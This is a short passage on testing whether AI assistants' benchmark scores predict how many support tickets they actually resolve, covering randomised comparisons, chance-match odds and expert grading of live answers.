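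A direct test would send users at random to different assistants and check whether those with higher benchmark scores also solve more tickets. The test needs several assistants to be convincing, because the two rankings would match by luck one time in six with three assistants and one time in 24 with four. Few projects will run four assistants at once. A project with only one can have an expert grade 100 of its live answers without knowing what happened next, then check whether users reopened the tickets with good grades less often.
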